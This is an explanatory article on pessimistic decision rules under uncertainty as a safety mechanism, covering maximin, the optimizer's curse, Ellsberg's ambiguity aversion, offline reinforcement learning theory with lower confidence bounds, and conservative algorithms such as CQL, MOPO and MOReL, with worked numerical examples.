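# Pessimism toward unknown outcomes as a safety mechanism in reinforcement learning, Bayesian agents and language models

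## What pessimism toward unknown outcomes means

In machine decision-making, pessimism is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. A pessimistic system scores each option by the worst, or nearly the worst, result it could have under any explanation of the world that still fits the evidence, then picks the option with the best score. The more common rule scores each option by its average result across those explanations. The two rules tend to pick the same option unless evidence is scarce.

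Researchers have built pessimism into programs that learn from fixed records of past decisions, into mathematical models of ideal agents, and into the training of language models. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) argue for it on safety grounds. Designers cannot define and forbid every bad outcome in a complex environment, so they need an agent that is generally cautious about unfamiliar courses of action.

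### Policies, returns and hypotheses

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act to collect reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, define it as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions, so a policy may choose actions at random.

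The return is the total reward over a run. Many authors discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The same policy can produce different returns on different runs, because both the world and the policy can involve chance. A policy's expected return is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities.

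That average depends on how the world works, which the agent does not fully know. A hypothesis, or world-model, fills the gap: given the history so far and a proposed action, it supplies probabilities for the next observation and reward. Each hypothesis h therefore assigns every policy π an expected return, V(π, h). The hypothesis set H contains the hypotheses that the agent still treats as plausible given its data. The pessimistic rule, often called maximin, is then:

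choose the policy π that maximises the minimum of V(π, h) over all h in H.

In this formula, the agent averages over chance as usual within each hypothesis. It applies worst-case reasoning only across hypotheses, by taking the minimum of those averages.

If the true world is in H, the chosen policy's true expected return cannot be lower than its pessimistic value, because that value is the policy's minimum expected return across all worlds in H. This guarantee does not hold if the true world is missing from H.

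### The set, the score and the fallback

A working design has to specify which hypotheses to consider, how to turn them into a score, and what to do when no option scores well.

Designers choose the hypothesis set in different ways. Cohen and Hutter add hypotheses in order of current probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes a threshold. In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues include any dynamics and reward function compatible with the recorded data and some prior knowledge of the environment. Another common method is to include every model within a certain distance of a reference model. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) argues that this method gives the designer no precise control over which alternatives count as plausible.

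A program can score an option by estimating its value and subtracting a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate, rather than by taking a literal minimum. Smit, Ponnambalam and colleagues describe pessimism in this form, as acting on a lower bound for the value. This takes less computation than searching a large set of worlds for the worst one, but it protects the agent only if the penalty is large enough to cover the actual error in the estimate.

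In Cohen and Hutter's design, the agent's fallback is a mentor, either a person or a known-safe policy, to which it can hand its decision. It always does so when the best available pessimistic value is 0, the bottom of their reward scale. Other designs could use a default action as the fallback, or have no fallback.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent must choose between actions A and B and has two hypotheses about the reward each action gives. The weight of a hypothesis is the probability the agent currently assigns to it.

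| | Hypothesis 1 (weight 0.8) | Hypothesis 2 (weight 0.2) | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Action B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

B has the higher average reward, but A does better in the worst case. A pessimistic agent picks A only if its set of hypotheses includes Hypothesis 2. Under Cohen and Hutter's procedure with a threshold of 0.7, Hypothesis 1 is enough on its own because its weight is 0.8, so the agent compares 0.6 with 0.9 and picks B. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent has to add Hypothesis 2, which lowers B's score to 0, so it picks A. If the weights are accurate, picking A gives up 0.12 in expected reward. If new evidence then lowers the weight of Hypothesis 2 to 0.05, Hypothesis 1 alone passes the 0.9 threshold and the agent switches to B.

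The threshold looks only at how probable a hypothesis is, and ignores how bad things would be if it were true. Change B's payoff under Hypothesis 2 from 0 to −10. B's average falls to −1.28 and an averaging agent rejects it, yet an agent with a threshold of 0.7 still takes B, having dropped Hypothesis 2 before looking at any payoffs. So a pessimist with a small hypothesis set can be more reckless than an agent that averages. (Cohen and Hutter confine rewards to the range from 0 to 1, which limits the damage in their setting but does not remove the effect.)

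If A in the original table also yielded 0 under Hypothesis 2, both actions would score 0 at a threshold of 0.9. The rule could not separate them, even though B would be at least as good as A under both hypotheses. The agent could break the tie by comparing averages, but it would then choose B and accept a one-in-five chance of the worst result, which the high threshold was meant to prevent. The tied score of 0 shows that no available action is acceptable under every live hypothesis. Maximin doesn't specify what to do in that case, so the design needs a fallback.

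### The optimizer's curse

Marking down attractive options has a statistical justification that does not depend on fear of disaster. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision-maker who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. Picking the highest estimate favours options whose values have been overestimated.

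In their simplest case, several options all have a true value of 0. An analyst estimates each one independently, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is too high by 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The average error is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. It also grows with the number of options, though at a diminishing rate, so a more thorough search makes the highest estimate less trustworthy.

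Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the overestimate of the option that looks best averages zero or more, even when the options' true values differ. That option has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's and a true value no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large as the error on the truly best option. The error on the truly best option averages zero because the estimates aren't used to decide which option is truly best.

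Real differences between the options weaken the curse, though less than the 2006 article reported. Smith and Winkler had also simulated three options whose true values were evenly spaced. In their *Correction*, Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed an error in that simulation. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first published, and the analyst picks the truly best option 73% of the time. Errors that the options share also weaken the curse, because raising every estimate equally does not change which option is chosen.

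Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that does not assume the worst case. They combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates toward that expectation. For example, if true values vary around 0 as widely as the noise does, the correct adjustment halves every estimate. Choosing by the adjusted values removes the curse if the prior is right. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, and a system in unfamiliar territory may have no good source for them.

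Pessimism needs less information, but it changes the choice only in some cases. Subtracting the same penalty from ten equally noisy estimates lowers the highest estimate but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when some estimates are more uncertain than others. For example, one option might have an estimated value of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another an estimated value of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting one standard deviation from each gives scores of 0.9 and 0.2, so the less uncertain option wins. Uncertainty also varies between estimates when an agent learns from a fixed dataset. Smit and colleagues attribute poor results in that setting to overestimated values for states and actions that the data barely cover.

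### Unknown odds, known odds and risk aversion

Suppose the agent learns that B is a lottery with known odds, paying 0.9 four times in five and nothing otherwise. The possible payoffs and the figure of 0.8 are the same as before, but there is now only one hypothesis, under which B has an expected return of 0.72. A pessimistic agent therefore chooses B at any threshold. An agent that still prefers A's certain 0.6 is risk-averse, because it accepts a lower average payoff to avoid risk even when it knows the odds. Economists usually represent this preference with a utility curve that flattens as payoffs rise. The difference between pessimism and risk aversion matters in practice because more data can shrink the set of hypotheses but cannot reduce the randomness of the lottery.

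In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, used this distinction to challenge the standard theory of rational choice. In one of his thought experiments, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A person bets on a colour and wins $100 for drawing it. Most of the people he asked preferred the first urn whether they were betting on red or black. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, since red and black cannot both have a probability below one half in the second urn.

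Risk aversion cannot explain the pattern. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so only the chance of winning matters, whatever the shape of the utility curve. Maximin explains it by judging each bet on its worst case. The worst mixture for a bet on either color contains no balls of that color, so any bet on the unknown urn has a worst-case chance of winning of 0, compared with one half for the known urn.

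Ellsberg wrote that people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though he did not think they literally expect the worst. His 1961 rule combines the expected value under the best-estimate probabilities with the lowest expected value under any reasonable probabilities, and it gives more weight to the first as confidence in the estimate rises. For the original A and B, with the weighted average as the best estimate, the rule picks B only when the weight on that estimate exceeds about 0.83.

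Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) gave the strict minimum an axiomatic foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. They proved that a person's preferences satisfy a short list of conditions exactly when the person ranks options by minimum expected utility over some set of probability distributions. The distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion, which requires that someone indifferent between two options find a random mixture of them at least as good as either. With Ellsberg's second urn, for example, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains, although either bet alone could have no chance of winning. The theorem shows that maximin is a coherent way to choose, but it derives the set of distributions from preferences a person already has, and the designer of a machine has to supply that set.

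### Early worst-case learning

Reinforcement learning researchers adopted a harsher form of worst-case reasoning in the 1990s. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that expected value can be a misleading criterion and proposed judging a policy by the worst run it could produce. García and Fernández (2015) reproduce his example in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Two policies have nearly equal expected returns, 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ, but the worst run of the first yields only 44 + 2γ, while every run of the second yields its expected return. Heger's criterion selects the second policy, even though its expected return is one point lower.

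His algorithm, Q̂-learning, stores a value for each action in each state. After every step it compares the stored value with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and keeps whichever is lower. Stored values can therefore never rise, so one unlucky result permanently lowers an action's value, however rare that result is.

Chris Gaskett tested Heger's method, Q̂-learning, in 2003 on a simulated cliff world where chance affects where the agent's moves take it. García and Fernández report his conclusion that such extreme pessimism can do more harm than good. This is probably because, when any route might end in a fall, the worst case gives the agent little basis for choosing between routes. Gaskett's own variant scores the next state by a blend of its best and worst actions. With equal weight on the two, it was as pessimistic as Q̂-learning, but the agent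 reached its goal in some cases, which it never did under Q̂-learning. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Mihatsch and Neuneier had also judged the worst-case criterion too restrictive for most purposes. Heger had already proposed a milder version that ignores returns whose probability is below a chosen level.

García and Fernández classify both Heger's and Gaskett's methods as guarding against randomness in the environment, and treat errors in the agent's model of the environment as a separate problem. By this classification, Q̂-learning is closer to extreme risk aversion than to pessimism as defined here. An agent using it would turn down a lottery with known odds because of one unlikely bad draw. Work on robust Markov decision processes instead takes the minimum over hypotheses. This weights a known one-in-a-million accident by its probability and applies the worst case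 only to what the agent does not know.

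## Penalties for missing data: what is proved in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a dataset of past states, actions and rewards, and cannot run trials of its own. Its uncertainty comes from gaps in this dataset. Yin and colleagues argue that most real-life problems are offline problems, because experimenting on the task is often unsafe, illegal or costly. For example, a hospital may have years of treatment records, but it cannot let a learning program try out drugs on patients.

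An agent that can experiment corrects its own overestimates. If it overrates an action, it takes the action, receives less reward than expected and lowers the estimate. Online algorithms often encourage this by adding a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions, so that the agent gathers data about them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the same bonus is counterproductive offline. The agent cannot collect the missing data, so its estimates stay inflated and it confidently chooses actions with little evidence behind them. The mistake becomes apparent only when someone deploys the policy.

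### Why rarely tried actions look good

The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state and several actions, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. The obvious approach is the greedy rule, which picks the arm with the highest average in the records. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, give an example where this fails. The best arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while every other arm gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Almost all the records come from the best arm. If another arm appears only once and gave 1 that time, the greedy rule picks it and then gets an average reward of 0.25. They also prove that for any dataset size of at least 500 records, there is a bandit problem in which the best arm supplies more than 90% of the records on average, yet the greedy rule's expected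 reward is almost 0.3 below the best arm's.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the cause a spurious correlation. The agent uses the same records to estimate the arms and to choose between them, which leads to the optimizer's curse. The arm with the fewest records has the noisiest average, so it has the best chance of ranking first by luck. In tasks with several steps, the error spreads to earlier actions, because the value of an early action depends on the estimated value of the best action after it. An overestimate in one rarely recorded final state can raise the estimated value of every route that leads there.

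### Lower confidence bounds

A pessimistic agent scores each arm by a lower confidence bound, which is roughly the lowest average reward that is plausible given the records. One such bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Xie (2025) use as their starting point in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. If an arm has n independent recorded rewards between 0 and 1, its true average is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the recorded average with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 5%, this margin is about 1.36/√n. The agent subtracts the margin from the recorded average as a penalty.

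| | Pulls | Recorded average | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.043 | 0.557 |
| Arm 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.960 | 0.040 |

The greedy rule picks Arm 2 and the lower bound picks Arm 1. Two payouts in two pulls are weak evidence, since an arm that pays 1 only half the time would produce the same record one time in four. Arm 2 would need ten pulls without a failure to overtake Arm 1. (The 5% applies to each arm separately. Rashidinejad and colleagues widen the margin so that all the bounds hold together, which lowers the two scores to 0.553 and −0.047 and leaves the choice the same.)

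If every arm's true average lies within its margin, the rule guarantees that the agent loses at most twice the best arm's penalty, however uncertain the other arms are. The chosen arm is worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best arm's lower bound because the agent picked the arm with the highest one. The best arm's lower bound is at most two penalties below its true average, because the record may understate the arm by one penalty and the agent then subtracts another.

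If Arm 1 is the best, this caps the loss at 0.086. If Arm 2 is the best, the cap is 1.92, which guarantees nothing because rewards only run from 0 to 1. If Arm 2 averaged 0.9, the cautious agent would earn an average of 0.3 less per turn than if it chose Arm 2, and it would never learn that Arm 2 was better.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang carry this idea over to tasks with many steps. In their setting each run lasts H steps, each step pays between 0 and 1, and the dataset holds K recorded runs. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step, where there is no future to estimate, and works backward. At step h it does the following:

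1. For each state and action, it estimates the immediate reward plus the score of the state that comes next. It has already computed those scores for step h + 1, and after the last step they are all 0.
2. It subtracts a penalty, Γ_h(s, a), which is larger where the records say less about action a in state s.
3. It cuts the result off at 0 from below and at H − h + 1 from above, since the remaining steps cannot pay more than that.
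4. In each state it chooses the action with the highest result, and that result becomes the state's score. It then moves back to step h − 1.

Working backward lets the agent avoid a well-recorded action because of where it leads. Suppose the agent first chooses between two doors, neither of which gives a reward, and the data contain 1,000 runs through each. The first door leads to a room with a single action, which has Arm 1's record. The second leads to a room where people took one action 998 times for an average reward of 0.3 and another action twice for an average of 1.0. A greedy learner values the second room at 1.0 and goes there. The pessimistic algorithm scores that room's two actions at 0.257 and 0.040, so it values the second room at 0.257 and the first at 0.557. Both doors carry the same penalty, so the agent takes the first.

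The main theorem needs a valid penalty. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the penalty has to be at least as large as the error in the one-step estimate for every state, action and step at once. When that holds, the algorithm's loss satisfies

loss ≤ 2 × the sum over h = 1, …, H of E*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)].

The loss is the optimal policy's expected return minus the learned policy's. E* is an average over the states and actions that the optimal policy would visit in the true environment. The agent learns its policy without knowing which states and actions those are.

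Jin and colleagues prove this by splitting the loss of any such learner into three parts. The first comes from estimation errors along the learned policy's path. It causes the harm in the greedy case, because the learned policy favors overestimated actions. A valid penalty removes every overestimate, so this part cannot add to the loss. The second comes from failing to choose the highest-scoring action, and it adds nothing because the algorithm always chooses that action. The third comes from estimation errors along the optimal policy's path, each of which is at most twice the penalty at that point.

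The size of the penalty needed depends on the environment. If there are few enough states to count visits to each, the penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the count. Jin and colleagues also analyze the linear case, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. The penalty is then β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ lists the features of the state and action and the matrix Λ describes how much the data vary in each direction of feature space. The multiplier β is proportional to dH, up to a logarithmic factor. If the data cover the optimal path well, the loss falls in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

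They also prove that for any algorithm there is a linear environment and a dataset on which its loss, divided by the same sum along the optimal path without the factor β, is on average at least some fixed constant. They conclude that pessimism is optimal in the worst case, up to factors of the dimension and the horizon.

### Why covering one good policy is enough

The sum runs only along the optimal policy's path, so gaps in the data elsewhere do not weaken the guarantee. Earlier theory usually required the data to cover much more. Researchers measure coverage by dividing how often a policy would visit a given state-action pair by how often that pair appears in the data. The largest such ratio for a policy π is its concentrability coefficient, C^π. A value of 1 means the data match the policy's own behaviour, and an infinite value means the policy would visit a state-action pair that never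 appears in the data.

Older guarantees required a small coefficient for every policy the learner might consider, and Jiang and Xie describe a case where no dataset can meet that requirement. In a branching tree where each sequence of actions leads to its own endpoint, the largest coefficient is at least the number of sequences, which is more than a million with two actions and 20 steps. A dataset can still cover the single best path perfectly in the same tree. Yin and colleagues call single-policy coverage arguably the weakest assumption under which a learner can accurately find the optimal value.

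Jiang and Xie derive the same bound for any comparison policy, not just the optimal one, with the penalties summed along that policy's path. If the records never include the best treatment but often include the second-best, the agent does nearly as well as the second-best. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, had already shown that a more conservative update can find approximately the best policy within the region the data cover.

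The learned policy can also beat the people who produced the data. Jin and colleagues point out that records of bad actions do no harm, so the agent can learn the best policy from a demonstrator who often departed from it, as long as the demonstrator followed each part of it often enough. But if the data contain no good actions, the agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as mediocre policies.

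### Between imitation and exploration

When experts produced the data, an agent could copy the experts. Rashidinejad and colleagues studied how pessimism performs on data that range from pure expert behaviour to full coverage, using the optimal policy's coefficient, C*, as the scale. At C* = 1 the data contain only expert behaviour, and at larger values more of the data record other behaviour.

In bandits, the lower-bound rule loses on the order of √(C*/N) with N records, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can do better in the worst case when C* is 2 or more. When C* is below 2, the best arm supplies more than half of the records, and simply picking the arm that people chose most often, without looking at the rewards, does much better. If the best arm supplies ten elevenths of the records, the paper's formula puts the expected loss from picking the most-chosen arm below 0.00002 after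 20 records. When C* is above 2, picking the most-chosen arm can fail completely.

With a very large penalty, the lower-bound rule picks the most-played arm, and with no penalty it is the greedy rule. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty is best for concentrability coefficients both below and above 2, so a designer who does not know how close the data are to expert play cannot tune the rule to be optimal in both ranges.

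The problem goes away when there are at least two situations to act in and actions do not affect which one comes next. With S situations, the loss is then on the order of √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N, which is the best possible rate across the whole range of C*. For pure expert data (C* = 1), the first term vanishes, and ten times the data cuts the loss tenfold rather than about threefold. For full multi-step tasks, near-optimality is proved at the two ends of the range and conjectured for the middle.

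### Sharper penalties and larger problems

A penalty based only on counts penalizes a predictable action as much as an erratic one. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, also base the penalty on how much the recorded outcomes vary, so the agent needs fewer records where outcomes vary little. In a deterministic environment where the data reach every state and action, the loss then falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded runs. They prove a nearly matching lower bound for individual problems, not only for the hardest one in a class. They also give a version of their upper bound on the loss that makes no assumption about what the data cover.

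Later work has answered many of the remaining questions. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) extends single-policy guarantees to tasks that run indefinitely and are judged by their long-run average reward. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes one central question as settled, namely how many records a learner needs in the worst case if it builds a model of the environment.

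Large state spaces are harder because the agent has to generalise from states it has seen to states it has not. Pessimistic value iteration needs a trustworthy margin of error for each state and action. There is a formula for this margin in linear regression but not for neural networks, so practical deep-learning algorithms use substitutes. Jiang and Xie describe an alternative that avoids separate margins. The learner keeps every candidate value function that fits the records to within a tolerance, scores each policy by the lowest value any of them gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. This is the maximin rule with value functions in place of world-models.

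The alternative also needs coverage of only one policy, but the candidates must include the true value function of every policy under consideration, which is a form of realizability. *A Tutorial* (2025) cites a proof that including the value function of a single policy is not enough, even with other favourable conditions. Its intuitive explanation is that an algorithm has to evaluate each policy it meets while learning, and errors build up if it cannot represent those values. Finding the lowest-scoring candidate is also computationally difficult outside the linear case.

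### Is pessimism uniquely optimal?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dispute the conclusion that pessimism has an advantage in the worst case. They study bandits with a fixed number of records for each arm, and score an arm by its recorded average plus α/√n, where n is its number of records. A negative α gives the pessimistic rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that favours arms with few records. They prove that for every α in a broad range around zero, the rule's worst-case loss is within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable.

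The two arms in the table show why. The greedy and optimistic rules do badly if Arm 2 is really bad, and the pessimistic rule does badly if it is really the best. Two pulls are too few to tell which is true, and the worst case over both possibilities is about equally bad for all three rules. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem, so any rule that does well on one problem does far worse than necessary on another.

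This is compatible with the earlier theorems, which take the worst case over different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the best arm supplies at least a fraction 1/C* of the records, which rules out the problems where a pessimistic algorithm does worst. Jin and colleagues measure loss relative to how well the data cover the optimal path, so a large loss counts for little when coverage is poor. Whether pessimism is the right choice therefore depends on whether the data include good actions.

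Xiao and colleagues give two reasons to think it often is. Suppose that m of k arms, picked at random, have unlimited records and the rest have one each. The pessimistic rule then has a smaller loss bound than the optimistic rule unless the well-recorded arms are exactly the m worst. With ten arms, five of them well recorded, the probability of that exception is 1 in 252. With two arms, one of them well recorded, it is one half, so pessimism has no advantage. This argument compares bounds rather than actual losses, but pessimism was also the best of the three rules in their simulations on a growing share of problems as the number of arms rose. Optimism won where the data included very few trials of the good arms.

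Their other argument uses a different criterion, which divides the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when the estimator is told which arm is best. By this measure, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the losses of the greedy and optimistic rules can be larger by an unbounded factor. Under this criterion, a learner must do well when the data are informative about the best arm, and its losses count for less when they are not. That is reasonable, though a designer who worries about missing an untried cure might reject it.

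Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive pessimism from a different criterion, the probability of "disappointment", which occurs when a policy's true average reward is lower than its estimate. Among estimators for which this probability shrinks exponentially at a chosen rate as the data grow, they prove that the least conservative one takes the policy's lowest average reward across all environments close enough to the data. Computing this exactly is intractable in general, so they approximate it.

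A designer could also try to limit regret directly, which can lead to a different choice. Suppose the records place one arm's average between 0.4 and 0.6 and another's between 0.2 and 0.8. The pessimistic rule picks the first because its lower bound is higher. Yet either arm could turn out 0.4 worse than the other, and choosing between them by a fair coin toss halves the worst-case expected regret to 0.2. Jiang and Xie use a similar case to show that maximising the lower bound and minimising regret are different aims.

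### Rare disasters and wrong rewards

All of these theorems bound lost expected reward, but none bounds the chance of a catastrophe. For example, an action might earn a reward of 0.7 except for one time in a thousand, when it kills the patient and earns 0. Its average reward is 0.6993, so given enough records, a pessimistic learner will prefer it to an action that always earns 0.6, because the penalty covers only uncertainty about the average.

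A disaster that has not yet happened is no easier to guard against. One with a probability of 1 in 500 has about a 14% chance of never occurring in 1,000 trials. If the worst possible reward is 0, such a disaster lowers the average by at most 0.002, far too little to affect the choice between the arms. Suppose the reward scale instead runs from −1,000 to 1, so that it can express how bad the disaster would be. Hoeffding's margin grows with the range, so Arm 1's lower bound drops from 0.557 to about −42, although its records contain no disaster. The agent would prefer a default action worth 0 to Arm 1 until it had about five million disaster-free records. A penalty based on the spread of outcomes would need far fewer. The protection against rare disasters therefore comes largely from the reward scale, which the designer has to choose.

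The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the recorded rewards. Jin and colleagues assume that the true environment generated the recorded rewards and next states, and that these depend on the past only through the recorded state and action. The first condition fails when the recorded reward measures the wrong thing, or when it is only a learned prediction, as in language-model training. If a hospital counts every discharge as a success, including patients who return a week later, more data will narrow the margin around the wrong number, and the penalty will shrink with it. Hospital records can break the second condition if doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked sicker in ways nobody recorded.

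## Conservative offline algorithms in practice

Neural networks lack the error margins that the theory relies on, so practical offline algorithms add caution in other ways. Some lower the estimated values of actions missing from the data. Others train the policy inside a learned simulator and penalise it for going where the simulator is unreliable. A third group keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. The best-known algorithms of the first two kinds date from 2020. Newer ones score higher, though most use the same ideas.

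Researchers compare these algorithms mainly on D4RL, a public collection of datasets for simulated tasks. In three of the tasks, a robot (the hopper, the walker or the half-cheetah) must move forward as fast as possible. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The datasets for each robot differ in quality. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a half-trained one, "medium-replay" data from the whole course of that policy's training, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of half-trained and expert policies.

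### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a network, called a Q-function, whose output Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Training moves each Q(s, a) toward a target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted Q-value of the policy's next action. In offline training, the data may not contain that next action. The network outputs a value for it anyway, and because training also steers the policy toward high Q-values, the policy shifts toward actions whose returns the network overestimates.

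Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to this training. The main version of their algorithm, CQL, minimises

α × average over recorded states of [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over recorded actions] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)².

- The log-sum-exp term is a soft maximum, close to the highest Q-value in the state. Minimising it lowers the values of whichever actions look best.
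- The subtracted average raises the values of actions that appear in the data.
- The squared error is the ordinary training objective. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes it as an anchor that holds recorded actions near their targets while the penalty pushes the others down.
- The weight α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a state has one recorded action with a Q-value of 1 and one unrecorded action with a Q-value of 3. The bracket equals 3.13 − 1 = 2.13, and training pushes the unrecorded value down strongly. If that value falls to −3, the bracket shrinks to 0.02 and the push almost disappears. The penalty therefore acts mainly on unrecorded actions that look better than the recorded ones.

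Kumar and colleagues prove that without the subtracted average, a large enough α makes every Q-value a lower bound on the true value. Subtracting the average can leave some individual values too high, but the policy's average value in each state is still a lower bound. This gives up some protection to avoid needless pessimism. The α required shrinks as the data grow. For the full algorithm, the proof also assumes that the policy changes slowly during training.

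CQL improved most over earlier methods on mixed data. On a combination of random and expert hopper runs, it scored 110.5, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 11.1. On purely random hopper data, it scored 10.8, slightly below the best earlier method's 12.0.

### Penalising or stopping imagined runs

A model-based algorithm trains a network to predict the next state and reward, then trains the policy on runs simulated by that network. The policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, for example by moving in a way that only works in the simulation. To find where the model is unreliable, designers usually train an ensemble of several networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights. The networks' predictions tend to disagree more where data are scarce.

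*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty from each imagined reward, giving r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where u estimates the model's error. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's real return is at least its return in the penalised model. The learned policy's real return is then at least that of any other policy minus twice the total penalty that the other policy would collect in the model. This guarantee has the same form as the theorem on lost reward for pessimistic value iteration.

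The λ that guarantees this can be very large. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the general formula gives λ = 99, so a model error of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99, nearly the largest reward available in a step. In practice, Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ. For u they use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, which is not guaranteed to cover the true error. This standard deviation also includes the environment's own randomness, so MOPO penalizes actions with random outcomes even when the data covers them well, in addition to unfamiliar actions. This makes it partly risk-averse.

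*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) ends an imagined run as soon as the predictions of any two networks in the ensemble differ by more than a threshold. The run then moves to a permanent "HALT" state with a very low reward. MOPO's gradual penalty, by contrast, lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states.

Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies in a learned model with no safeguard. The policies did well early in training, but on three of the four robots their real performance soon fell, a sign that they were exploiting the model. With the cut-off, real performance rose almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic model never greatly exceeded the real return. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since adapted MOPO's penalty to train policies for physical robots.

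### Staying close to recorded behaviour

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to stay close to the data. It trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions and ignores rewards. Other methods maximise estimated value but penalise the policy's distance from the recorded behaviour, measured for example by KL divergence. Many of these methods need a separate model of that behaviour, which is hard to build when the data come from several sources.

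CQL doesn't need this model, but its penalty has a similar effect. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in the setting they analyse, it is equivalent to penalising the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour. The penalty in each state is proportional to the average of π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1 over the policy's actions, where π_β is the recorded behaviour. For a policy that always takes one action, this average is 9 if that action makes up a tenth of the recorded actions in that state, and 99 if it makes up a hundredth.

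Staying close to the recorded data hurts performance when the task changes. Yu and colleagues took records of a half-cheetah running and relabelled them with a reward for jumping. The best recorded run scored 1,809 on the new task. MOPO averaged 4,017, while the best of the methods that stay close to the data averaged 1,070. MOPO was weaker on narrow data. On medium walker data it scored 17.8, while one of those methods scored 81.3, perhaps because the recorded actions varied too little for MOPO's model to generalise.

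### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A pessimistic learner's guarantee fails if the recorded rewards are wrong, but Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the learner can still behave well. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. For many of the agents, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On several hopper datasets, agents trained on these wrong rewards often beat both the policy that had produced the data and a policy trained to imitate it. A few also beat agents trained on the true rewards.

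The explanation is in how the records end. A hopper run stops when the robot falls and otherwise continues for 1,000 steps. Suppose the reversed rewards lie between −1 and 0 and average −0.5 in the records. A full run totals −500. A run that ends in a fall after 100 steps totals −50, but the data don't include what would have come next. If a pessimistic learner assumes the worst reward, −1, for each of the 900 missing steps, the short run scores −950 and the learner prefers to stay upright. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay in situations the data cover a survival instinct.

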